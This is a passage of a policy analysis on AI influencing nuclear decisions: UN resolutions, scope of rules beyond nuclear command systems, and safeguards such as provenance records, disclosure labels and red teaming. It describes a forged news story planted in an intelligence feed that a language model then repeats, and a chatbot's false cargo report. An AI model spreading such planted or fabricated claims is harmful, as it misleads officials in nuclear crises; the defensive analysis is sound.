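The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, deals specifically with AI in NC3. Its preamble describes much of the indirect pathway. The Assembly expressed concern that technical limits, outside interference and biases affecting training data could produce hallucinations and misleading outputs, which could lead to accidental nuclear use. It also mentioned "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and less time to respond.

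The operative paragraphs, which contain the requests, are much narrower. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use on their own. It also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures to keep NC3 under human control. A state could do all of this and still use a language model to draft the intelligence reports its leaders read, because that model is outside NC3.

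The resolution covers more than the Biden–Xi statement in one respect. It applies to all of NC3, so it would require human control over orders to change alert levels as well as orders to fire. But a person who raised the alert level because of the mislabelled trucks would still meet that requirement.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of these have nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that every nuclear weapon state abstained or voted against, so the resolution has no support from the governments it is meant to influence.

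France and the United Kingdom voted against the resolution even though its preamble takes note of their own broader promise. Their votes don't mean they had abandoned that promise. The resolution also describes nuclear disarmament as the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use. States that rely on nuclear deterrence could accept human control but object to that description, or to other states supervising their command systems. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, lists rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as limits on what the resolution can achieve.

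The following table shows how each text applies to the example in which a model mislabels the fuel trucks and a leader responds by raising the alert.

| Text | Nuclear-armed states that accepted it | What humans must control | Would it have applied to the model's mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Perhaps, if the labelling was "critical" and an alert counts |
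| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | France, Pakistan, United Kingdom, United States | The same | The same |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence authorization act for 2025 | United States | Carrying out the president's decision | No |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | None | NC3 systems | No, because the model was outside NC3 |

The resolution put its subject on the Assembly's agenda for the session that began in September 2026. It is unclear whether states voted on a follow-up resolution that autumn.

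### Talks on military AI in general

A separate series of UN resolutions covers military AI of every kind. The UN disarmament office's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* includes decision-support systems among the applications of military AI. The General Assembly adopted the first resolution in December 2024. Excerpts in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* include concern about biased datasets and a call for safeguards on human judgement and control over the use of force. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, states also acknowledged the risks of miscalculation and escalation, and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons.

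The resolution comes closer to covering indirect pathways, but it only encourages states to address the problems. Support from the United States, the most important military power, has also weakened. When a committee of the Assembly voted on the 2024 text, only North Korea and Russia opposed it. A year later the committee approved a follow-up by 166 votes to 5, with the United States among the opponents. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States objected to "centralized control over a critical technology".

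The follow-up resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first gathering on the subject under UN auspices. The meeting was an "informal exchange" between governments and non-governmental organisations, so it could not produce a binding agreement.

The UN resolutions on nuclear weapons make requests only about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the resolutions on military AI create no special duty for systems that inform nuclear decisions. An intelligence platform outside NC3 that informs these decisions is therefore subject only to general encouragement. A third UN text, which Russia proposed in 2026, covers AI for development and expressly excludes military use. A committee approved it in November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to the Russian technology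 site CNews.

Meetings on nuclear weapons have not filled the gap. The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). It was the third review conference in a row to fail. In December, the 75 parties to the nuclear weapons ban treaty called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). They also warned about AI in nuclear command systems, but ETV Bharat reported that all nine nuclear-armed states had stayed away from the meeting.

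The United States and China have made some progress on their own. After a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel does not restrict what either country may build, but it could help more with a false report than a promise about the final nuclear decision would. For example, an American official preparing to board a Chinese ship could ask Beijing about the cargo. This would work only if someone doubted the report in time, was willing to reveal that doubt and could trust the answer.

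At the UN Security Council the same month, the American representative rejected global management of AI development, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, according to CNews.

### Deciding which systems a rule would cover

Shanahan describes automated launch as a danger that governments understand well and could prohibit relatively easily, and hidden influences on intelligence as more subtle. The strongest of the usual explanations for this difference concerns scope.

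A government can at least list the systems in its own NC3, even if the list is long. Saltini's 2023 study proposed a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models into NC3, with states using a scoring system to decide which models were high-risk. States would need the scoring system because a ban on everything called AI would force them to remove the simpler, rule-based AI that NC3 already contains.

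This boundary is unclear because countries define NC3 differently. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command-and-control systems, whereas the American definition covers infrastructure for several functions, including situational awareness. The same promise about NC3 could therefore apply to different equipment in the two countries. An American lawyer might argue that an intelligence platform belongs to NC3 because it contributes to situation monitoring. Negotiators could settle these differences by agreeing on a list of functions, since the number of systems in dispute is limited.

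A rule on nuclear-adjacent systems is harder to write because it is difficult to define which systems it should cover. A list of named systems would miss many that matter. For example, an army might buy a model to count enemy tanks, and that model's mislabeling of trucks could still affect a nuclear decision. If the rule instead covered every system whose output can influence a nuclear decision, it would apply to almost every source of information a government has. The KGB's London office once sent Moscow a story from a British newspaper as a report of strategic importance, so a rule this broad would have covered the software that newspaper used.

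Governments could limit the rule to systems that are likely to influence nuclear decisions, but someone would have to predict where each system's reports will go. These predictions would be least reliable in a crisis, when staff search for any information that might explain an adversary's behaviour.

Negotiations on autonomous weapons show how long it can take to agree on a definition, even of a physical object. States began discussing them under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining them only in September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Two months later, the convention's members agreed to work towards an accord by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States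 and Russia, left it unclear whether any future measures would be binding. The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a proposal all the others support, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) explains.

### Unaware leaders, many owners and frequent updates

A leader can promise to make the final decision personally but cannot control AI use that nobody has disclosed. Adding AI to NC3 requires someone to approve, fund and install it, so the responsible commander should know it is there. An analyst, however, can use AI in an intelligence report within minutes and without asking anyone. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials discovered that the chatbot had contributed to the report only when they examined it closely.

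Responsibility is also more scattered outside NC3. The American armed services own the parts of NC3, but the head of STRATCOM leads the whole enterprise and can vouch for it in negotiations. No single officer could do the same for every intelligence agency, regional command and contractor whose work might reach the president. Some of the information comes from other countries. Curveball's claims reached Washington through German intelligence, and an American rule on AI would not cover a report that an ally had drafted with a language model.

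Commercial suppliers complicate this further, because a government's international commitments bind a company only through contracts or national law. The supplier may also know more about the model than the government does, including what data it was trained on and when it changed. After the Minab school strike, Palantir denied responsibility for the data in Maven. That division of responsibility may be reasonable in a contract, but it leaves the government to check the data itself.

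Updates make any approval short-lived because a small change can matter, as Touchent's added instruction about language showed. Suppose a military uses 50 AI tools outside NC3 and the suppliers update each one six times a year. Reviewers would have to examine 300 new versions a year. If they also wanted to know how the tools affect one another, they would have 1,225 pairs to check.

A state that put a commercial model into NC3 would face the same problem, but it could freeze the version and isolate the system. An intelligence agency could do that too, but the drawbacks would be greater. It would give up improvements that reduce errors, and analysts who found the approved tool outdated might turn to a better, unapproved one.

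These arrangements also spread the blame for errors. A rule is easier to enforce if one person or office has to answer for breaking it. For that reason, accountability has been a central theme of the talks on autonomous weapons, as Su and colleagues note. A nuclear order passes through a short chain of officers with defined duties. But the error at Minab involved analysts, database staff, commanders and possibly a supplier, and each could reasonably have expected someone else to catch it. If an adversary had planted the wrong entry, investigators would also have had to divide the blame between two governments.

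### Secrecy, verification and military benefits

Secrecy explains less of the difference, because outsiders probably know less about direct integration than about a platform such as Maven, which its supplier advertises. NC3 is among the most secret equipment a state owns, and Saltini found that official sources gave few details about how the five recognised nuclear-weapon states intended to use advanced AI in their nuclear forces.

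Secrecy makes indirect pathways especially hard to trace inside a government. Tracing how an error might spread requires access to both the intelligence system and the nuclear plans, which few people have. The American agencies' 1988 finding about Soviet fears, for example, stayed in a closely guarded annex. The same secrecy would hinder a rule requiring agencies to map their indirect pathways.

Verification is hard in both cases. Inspectors can count missiles and measure silos, but they cannot tell from outside a building which software is running inside. A government could show visitors two officers authorising a launch without revealing whether an AI system had generated the warning on their screens. It could also remove a model before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards. The Biden–Xi statement has no provision for checking compliance, and resolution 80/23 calls only for published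 policies and voluntary reports.

Most leaders have their own reasons to follow the narrow rule, even without inspectors, because they would not want a machine to take the decision to use nuclear weapons away from them. They therefore give up little by promising to keep it. A state that expected to lose its leaders in a first strike might still want some form of automatic retaliation, and the Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter for that purpose. But states are much less tempted to automate this decision than to use AI in intelligence, where it saves time every day.

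Saltini found that all five recognised nuclear-weapon states saw value in AI for understanding the situation, detecting threats early and supporting decisions. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows why. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles which, by Su and colleagues' account, used AI for guidance and target recognition. One strike hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI in its nuclear-related response.

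That incentive applies as much to early warning, which is part of NC3, as to intelligence platforms outside it. AI's military benefits therefore make it hard to restrict almost everywhere except in the launch decision. A ban on all AI in NC3 would meet some of the same resistance as a rule on nuclear-adjacent systems. McGuire, for example, thinks the United States should use AI throughout NC3.

### The case that existing rules are enough

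A government could reasonably reply that it already has rules for bad intelligence, whatever produced it. Since 2007, Intelligence Community Directive 203 has required American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. An analyst who presented a chatbot's guess as established fact would already be violating these standards. The rules do not need a definition of AI or a list of nuclear-adjacent systems, and they do not go out of date when a supplier updates a model.

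Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A state could review targeting software in the same way, and some lawyers would say it must.

The two recent cases weaken this argument. The false report about the Chinese ship nearly led to a boarding. Either analytic standards did not apply to the report, which would be a gap in existing rules, or they applied and did not stop it from circulating. Central Command did not verify the Minab entry before firing, though it had every reason to. Defenders of the existing rules could answer that both cases call for better enforcement and that a new rule about AI might have failed in the same way. They would probably be right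 about Minab, where the main fault was an outdated database.

Weapons reviews suit this problem less well. Reviewers usually assess one system at a time, asking whether a weapon, means or method of warfare is lawful, and an intelligence summary is not clearly any of these. Even if reviewers examined the summarising tool, they would ask whether its use broke the law, and a lawful tool can still make a nuclear crisis more likely.

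At the UN in October 2025, Mozambique's delegate warned that "most of today's safeguards predate the age of algorithmic warfare", according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. Some older safeguards, such as dual phenomenology, still work against many errors. A more serious weakness than age is that each country sets its own intelligence standards. Good American standards do not prevent a false report in Moscow or Islamabad, and other governments cannot easily tell whether the Americans follow them.

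### The case for keeping the rule narrow

Other critics would accept that indirect pathways are dangerous but oppose an international rule on them. They could argue that armed forces would constantly break a rule broad enough to cover these pathways, often without knowing it, because analysts use AI in so many reports. Governments would then stop taking promises about AI and nuclear weapons seriously, including the promise that humans will decide on nuclear use. A state might also accuse a rival of breaking the rule during a crisis, and the rival could not prove its innocence. A narrow rule is easier to understand, and a clear violation of it, such as a machine launching a missile without human authorisation, would be hard to excuse.

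Past negotiations give this argument some support. The only joint statement on the subject by the American and Chinese presidents uses the narrow wording, and India's position in October 2026 was similarly narrow. The United States dropped the broader wording from its own Political Declaration. A demand to include every intelligence platform could make agreement with China or Russia impossible.

However, a narrower scope does not guarantee support. Resolution 80/23 did not cover intelligence platforms, yet no nuclear-armed state voted for it. There is also little sign that the broader promise has undermined the narrower one. The United States made the broader promise in 2022, before Biden agreed to the narrower statement with Xi, and France and the United Kingdom have described control over "informing" as their long-standing policy. The broader promise may have done no harm because it is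 so vague that it requires almost nothing. If so, a more precise version could cause the trouble critics expect.

A narrow rule may also lead governments that keep it to believe they have dealt with the risk from AI, when it covers only the last step. Shanahan welcomes the agreement on human control but worries that it draws attention away from the less understood problem of what leaders believe when they make the decision.

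## Proposed safeguards and what each would catch

Most proposed safeguards are steps a government could take within its own agencies, without waiting for a treaty. Researchers and former officials, most of them American, designed several of them for nuclear command systems, so they would need changes to work for an intelligence platform or a targeting database. Three cases help to show what each could do:

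- The Chinese ship: a chatbot misidentified the cargo, and an analyst put its answer into a standard intelligence report.
- A poisoned feed: an adversary places a forged story about missile launchers leaving their base on a news website. An intelligence agency copies the site onto its classified network every night, and a language model repeats the claim in a summary.
- Two reports with one error: two agencies run the same image-recognition model on the same photograph, and both report that fuel trucks are missile launchers.

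A safeguard may prevent an error by keeping the false claim out of any report, or detect the error before anyone acts on it. A weaker safeguard only slows the error by making readers hesitate or giving them time for another check.

### Mapping the influence of AI

Shanahan wants armed forces and intelligence agencies to map how AI in nuclear-adjacent systems could influence nuclear decisions, ranking the influences from the most likely to the most dangerous. Experts from companies and universities would help, and senior civilian and military leaders would receive the results. He wants the work to start now because in a crisis leaders may have no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence they receive.

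He does not prescribe a method. Working backwards from decisions is more manageable than following every AI tool's output forwards, which would be hopeless because almost any report could end up in a briefing. Staff could take twenty past exercises in which someone playing the president considered raising the alert, and trace the most important claims back to the original evidence. If fifteen of the twenty depended on counts of missile launchers, and one image-recognition model had produced most of those counts, staff would put that model first on the map.

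No government has published such a map, though secret ones may exist. Governments do review individual systems. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, lists a February 2026 evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, integrated Maven. The evaluation is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it considered nuclear decisions.

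Any map would go out of date. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy aims to give AI models to all three million of its civilian and military staff, at every level of classification, and no survey could keep track of that many users. But the routes reports take to a president probably change more slowly than the tools, so an incomplete map could still show where to put checks. The map would do harm if staff assumed that anything missing from it was safe, much as some Central Command staff did when Maven raised no warning.

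### Disclosing the use of AI

Shanahan also wants American national security leaders to require, at a minimum, explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support developing nuclear options. Generative AI models, such as those behind chatbots, produce text, images or other content.

That minimum would miss two of the three cases. The ship report supported a plan to board a merchant vessel, which is not a nuclear option. The model that mislabelled the trucks sorts images into categories, so it is not generative. A rule that covered both would have to apply to any AI that identified something or drew a conclusion, in any report that could lead to military action.

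It is unclear whether any agency has such a rule. The ship report apparently carried no label, so either no rule applied or the analyst did not follow it. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which retells Lillis and Cohen's story, describes a decentralised approach in which different AI systems operate under different rules. Some intelligence officials said the rapid adoption of AI was pressing analysts to produce and share information faster. An analyst under that pressure has little reason to fill in a form that might delay the report.

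Readers may ignore labels that appear everywhere. Suppose analysts use AI for 90 of every 100 reports, and in 80 of those it only translates or tidies the text. An "AI used" label would appear on 90 reports and give readers almost no information. If the label named the task, readers could pick out the ten reports in which AI had identified an object or drawn a conclusion.

Labels could also make readers discount good analysis. The description "still undergoing testing", which researchers assigned at random, probably made the West Point cadets discount some correct advice as well as some wrong advice. A better label would state something the reader can check, for example that a model identified the six launchers and nobody has opened the image yet. Labeling human analysts' work under the same rule would make readers less likely to see the label as a reason to distrust AI.

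### Provenance records and independent sources

Even a good label disappears when someone copies a sentence from the report into a summary. A US Senate bill, described in Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026), would try to solve a similar problem for the public by requiring AI companies to attach a visible notice and a machine-readable record of which system made the content and when. Large platforms could not remove either. The requirement would cover audio, video and images but leave text for further study, and most intelligence reports are text.

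An agency that controls its own software could attach a provenance record to each claim instead of to the whole document. A claim about six launchers, for example, would carry a code linked to the photograph, the version of the model that labelled it, the analyst who reported it and a note of whether anyone had opened the photograph. A summarising tool would have to attach the codes to every sentence it wrote. A separate program would reject sentences without codes, and a person could follow the codes to check whether the evidence supported each sentence.

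Ordinary software, not the language model, must write this record. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* warns that language models may invent sources and may give different outputs for identical inputs. The software would therefore have to log which documents the model retrieved and save its exact answer, since asking again might not reproduce it.

Good records would also let an agency trace a false report it has withdrawn, following the codes forwards to every summary, map and briefing that used the claim, and notify the people who received them. This might have stopped analysts from reusing the fabricator's report in the Curveball case.

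If an adviser briefed a president aloud, the record of what each important claim depends on would be lost unless the written briefing stated it in plain words. Secrecy would also limit the records, because a full record could expose an agent or a satellite's abilities. Agencies could replace a secret source's name with a code that stayed the same in every report. Readers would then see that 100 reports had one source without learning who it was, provided that allies used the same codes.

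Staff could also use those codes to check whether reports are independent. They would trace each report to its origin and look for anything the reports had in common, such as a photograph, a model, a human source or a website. In the fuel-truck case, they would find the same photograph and the same model, and would count the two reports as one. In the earlier illustrative calculation, that correction keeps the probability of an attack at about 0.5% instead of 20%.

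Two agencies that used the same model on different photographs would be a harder case, because their reports would be partly independent. Staff could ask an analyst who had not seen the model's label, and so could not defer to it, to identify the vehicles in one of the photographs. This check would also guard against dismissing real agreement merely because both agencies had bought the same software.

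### Fail-safe reviews and risk frameworks

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of whether nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct reviews that take account of AI. Including "related systems" would let reviewers examine an intelligence platform outside NC3. Williams lists intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support among the uses of AI that could affect how leaders interpret a warning.

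She argues that AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as the assumptions that systems behave largely as designed and that tests can adequately validate them. A review would also be hard to staff, because the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand advanced AI.

SIPRI cites an independent American review from 2022 and recommends that any new review consider technical failures of AI models and threats to information security. A review could help only by leading agencies to add a check or remove a tool before a false report appeared.

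Reviewers also need standards for judging a tool. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), 30 specialists who met in February 2025 knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to use more AI in NC3, and no agreed American guidance for comparing AI with other ways of getting the same benefit. Officials from the executive branch and Congress attended, which gives the finding some weight. But the meeting was unclassified, so secret guidance may have existed, and the government may have written some since.

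The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a memo by a policy fellow, proposes filling this gap with a framework that the government would still have to write. STRATCOM, the nuclear weapons agency and three Pentagon bodies, including the advanced research agency DARPA, would draft the framework. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior officials who approve the main decisions on modernising the arsenal.

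The framework could include three kinds of test. The first would measure how often a model fabricates information when working with the kind of data it would handle in service, including some secret data. In the second, testers would watch people use the model when tired, distracted or under pressure. In the third, they would simulate attacks on the model and its operators together. These tests would measure how many mistakes the model makes and whether people catch them.

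The memo covers NC3 and work on the nuclear stockpile, so the framework would not apply to a chatbot that reads cargo manifests. An intelligence agency could use the same tests, but someone would first have to order it to do so. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has adopted any part of the proposal.

Some American policy has moved away from such safeguards. The administration has revoked National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 directive on AI in national security. Gulf News reports that the three opposition senators who wanted investigations into the ship report and the Minab strike also criticised the revocation, and accused the Pentagon of treating governance requirements as obstacles to faster adoption.

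### Testing connected systems and training people

Shanahan calls for red teaming, in which testers play the adversary and try to make a system fail. To test a chain of systems, they could put a forged article into a copy of the open-source feed, with a harmless invented detail such as a fictional village. They would then search every later summary, map and briefing for that village. The test would show how far the claim travelled, where its caveats disappeared and whether anyone questioned it. If the village turned up in a product that the map of AI influences did not connect to the feed, the map would be missing a connection.

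Such tests can themselves cause a false alarm, as an exercise scenario did in November 1979, so testers would need a network with no connection to the real one. But a separate network never behaves exactly like the original. Shanahan concedes that no existing simulation can capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis, and calls exercises crucial but insufficient.

AI agents need limits as well as tests. Shanahan expects that enforcing prohibitions on an agent will be much harder than directing it towards specific tasks. An agency could therefore give an agent a short list of permitted actions and block everything else, including adding claims to an assessment without a person's approval. SIPRI's researchers suggest a shutdown mechanism for dangerous systems. This could stop an agent from doing more damage, but it would not withdraw a false report that people had already read.

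Training could help at the point where the ship error began. Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. That is only an impression, and age may not be the main factor. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians of similar age.

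The Federation of American Scientists recommends training people to think critically about AI under high stress and keeping up the skills they need to work without it. SIPRI's researchers add that military and diplomatic staff should learn to recognise AI-generated content. Training in recognition would help catch crude forgeries, but a well-written false document may contain nothing a trained reader could spot.

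Supervisors could measure whether training works by mixing known errors into practice assignments. If analysts missed 10 of 50, the estimated miss rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. The assignments would also need correct but surprising outputs. Otherwise analysts could score well by rejecting everything, including outputs like the correct one that the crew of the Vincennes disbelieved.

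Commanders rarely see the original evidence, so they need different training from analysts. They could practise asking how many separate observations support a claim and whether anyone has looked at them. Staff who expect those questions have a reason to find the answers before the briefing.

### Longer decision times

More time helps only if someone uses it to check the evidence. The wrong database entry for the Minab school survived for years.

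Participants at the Federation's workshop pointed out that a government can gain decision time without AI, possibly at less risk. For example, it could protect its forces and command posts well enough to survive an attack, giving its leaders less reason to fire before missiles landed. The workshop's report recommends comparing such changes with AI before adopting either.

For indirect pathways, a government could require somebody to examine the original evidence before it raises an alert on intelligence alone. This would take time in a crisis, but if a model reported launchers at 40 sites and each photograph took five minutes to examine, ten analysts could check them all in 20 minutes. A government with weeks of strategic warning could easily spare that, and the rule need not apply when satellites and radars have detected missiles in flight.

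Agencies could not check every report this thoroughly. If an agency issued 1,000 reports a day and each took half an hour to verify, it would need 500 hours of staff time a day. If only ten of those reports supported a military operation or a change of alert, checking just those would take five hours. Officials checked the ship report only after aircraft had taken off. If the boarding order had gone out a little sooner, an earlier check would have made a confrontation less likely.

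Pakistan may have only seconds to judge an incoming Indian missile, too little time for any photograph-checking procedure to help. Both countries would have to create more time through restraint, such as keeping missiles that could carry nuclear warheads away from the border.

### Hotlines and the need for cooperation

A state can map its own systems, label its reports, keep provenance records and train its analysts on its own. But American safeguards cannot stop Russia from reacting to a mistaken American alert, so governments also need a way to ask each other about suspicious events and to admit mistakes.

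SIPRI's researchers propose bilateral hotlines for incidents that involve AI, and think they could be particularly relevant to India and Pakistan. They cite as precedents the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 and a 2013 American–Russian link for cyber incidents. The American–Chinese channel announced in September 2026 is a step in this direction, though it is too new to judge. Chinese analysts used the ship incident to argue for cooperation on AI safety in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Their support shows some interest in the subject but does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

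An answer over a hotline is useful only if an innocent government would be more likely to give it than a guilty one. Suppose American officials had thought there was a 50% chance that the ship was carrying nuclear components. They would have learned little from a Chinese denial, because China would probably have denied it either way. An offer to let a third country inspect the cargo would have been better evidence. If China had a 60% chance of making that offer when the ship carried no nuclear components and a 5% chance when it did, the offer would have raised the probability that the ship carried none from 50% to 92%.

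A government can also report its own mistake without an agreement. After India's missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, India took two days to acknowledge the launch publicly. In a prompt message, a government might say that a fault caused the launch and that no more missiles would follow, and name an officer to take questions. The recipient would have to believe the message. Using the channel regularly for minor incidents would help, because each side could check the other's messages against its own sensor records.

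SIPRI's researchers also suggest agreements on behaviour, modelled on the 1972 Soviet–American agreement on incidents at sea and the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. For example, two governments could promise to contact each other before boarding a merchant ship over suspected nuclear cargo. Neither would need to inspect the other's software, and the promise would apply whether a chatbot or a person had made the mistake about the cargo.

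Explaining an AI error in detail could reveal weaknesses. For example, a government that explained exactly how its model mistook trucks for missile launchers would show adversaries how to build decoys. It could still admit the false identification and say that it was standing its forces down, without giving those details. Allies could share more with each other, and SIPRI's researchers suggest that nuclear-armed states which already cooperate should develop common frameworks for assessing AI risks. They compare this to past cooperation on permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from arming a nuclear weapon.

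### The safeguards against the three cases

The table assumes that people use each safeguard competently. "Detect" in the last column means finding that the two reports share a source. That alone does not show that the vehicles are trucks.

| Safeguard | Chinese ship report | Poisoned open-source feed | Two reports sharing one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of AI influences | Slow | Slow | Detect, if it shows that both agencies use one model |
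| Disclosure of generative AI in support of nuclear options | No effect, because boarding a ship is not a nuclear option | Slow, if the summary supports a nuclear option | No effect, because the image model is not generative |
| Disclosure of any AI that identifies things or draws conclusions | Slow | Slow | Detect, if the labels name the model and the photograph |
| Fail-safe review that covers AI | Prevent, if it had led to a check before release | Slow, if it had led to tighter rules on open sources | Detect, if it had led agencies to compare sources |
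| Risk framework, extended beyond NC3 | Prevent, if the chatbot had failed the tests | Slow | Prevent, if the model had failed on similar trucks |
| Provenance records | Detect, if someone follows the record to the manifest | Detect, if the website looks doubtful | Detect |
| Check for independent sources | Slow, by showing that one chatbot answer was the only basis | Slow, unless the forgery is on several sites | Detect |
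| Adversarial testing | Prevent, if it had exposed the missing check | Prevent forgeries like those in the tests | Prevent, if the tests had included similar trucks |
| Training | Prevent, if the analyst checks the answer | Slow | Detect, if a commander asks about sources |
| Longer decision time | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| Hotline or incident notice | Detect, if China offers proof | Slow, since the adversary may be the forger | Slow, unless the adversary offers proof |

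The poisoned feed is the hardest case because the software may work perfectly. The summary matches the document, it is correctly labeled as AI-written, and the provenance record leads to a real web page. If the forger has put the story on several unconnected sites, it may even pass a check for independent sources.

Evidence that the forger does not control could expose the forgery. An agency could photograph the base that the launchers have supposedly left, and a government could refuse to raise an alert on open sources alone. This would apply the idea behind dual phenomenology to strategic warning. An adversary could still park decoys on a nearby road and empty the base before the satellite passed, but that requires vehicles, crews and good timing, so it is harder than spending a few minutes writing a forged article.
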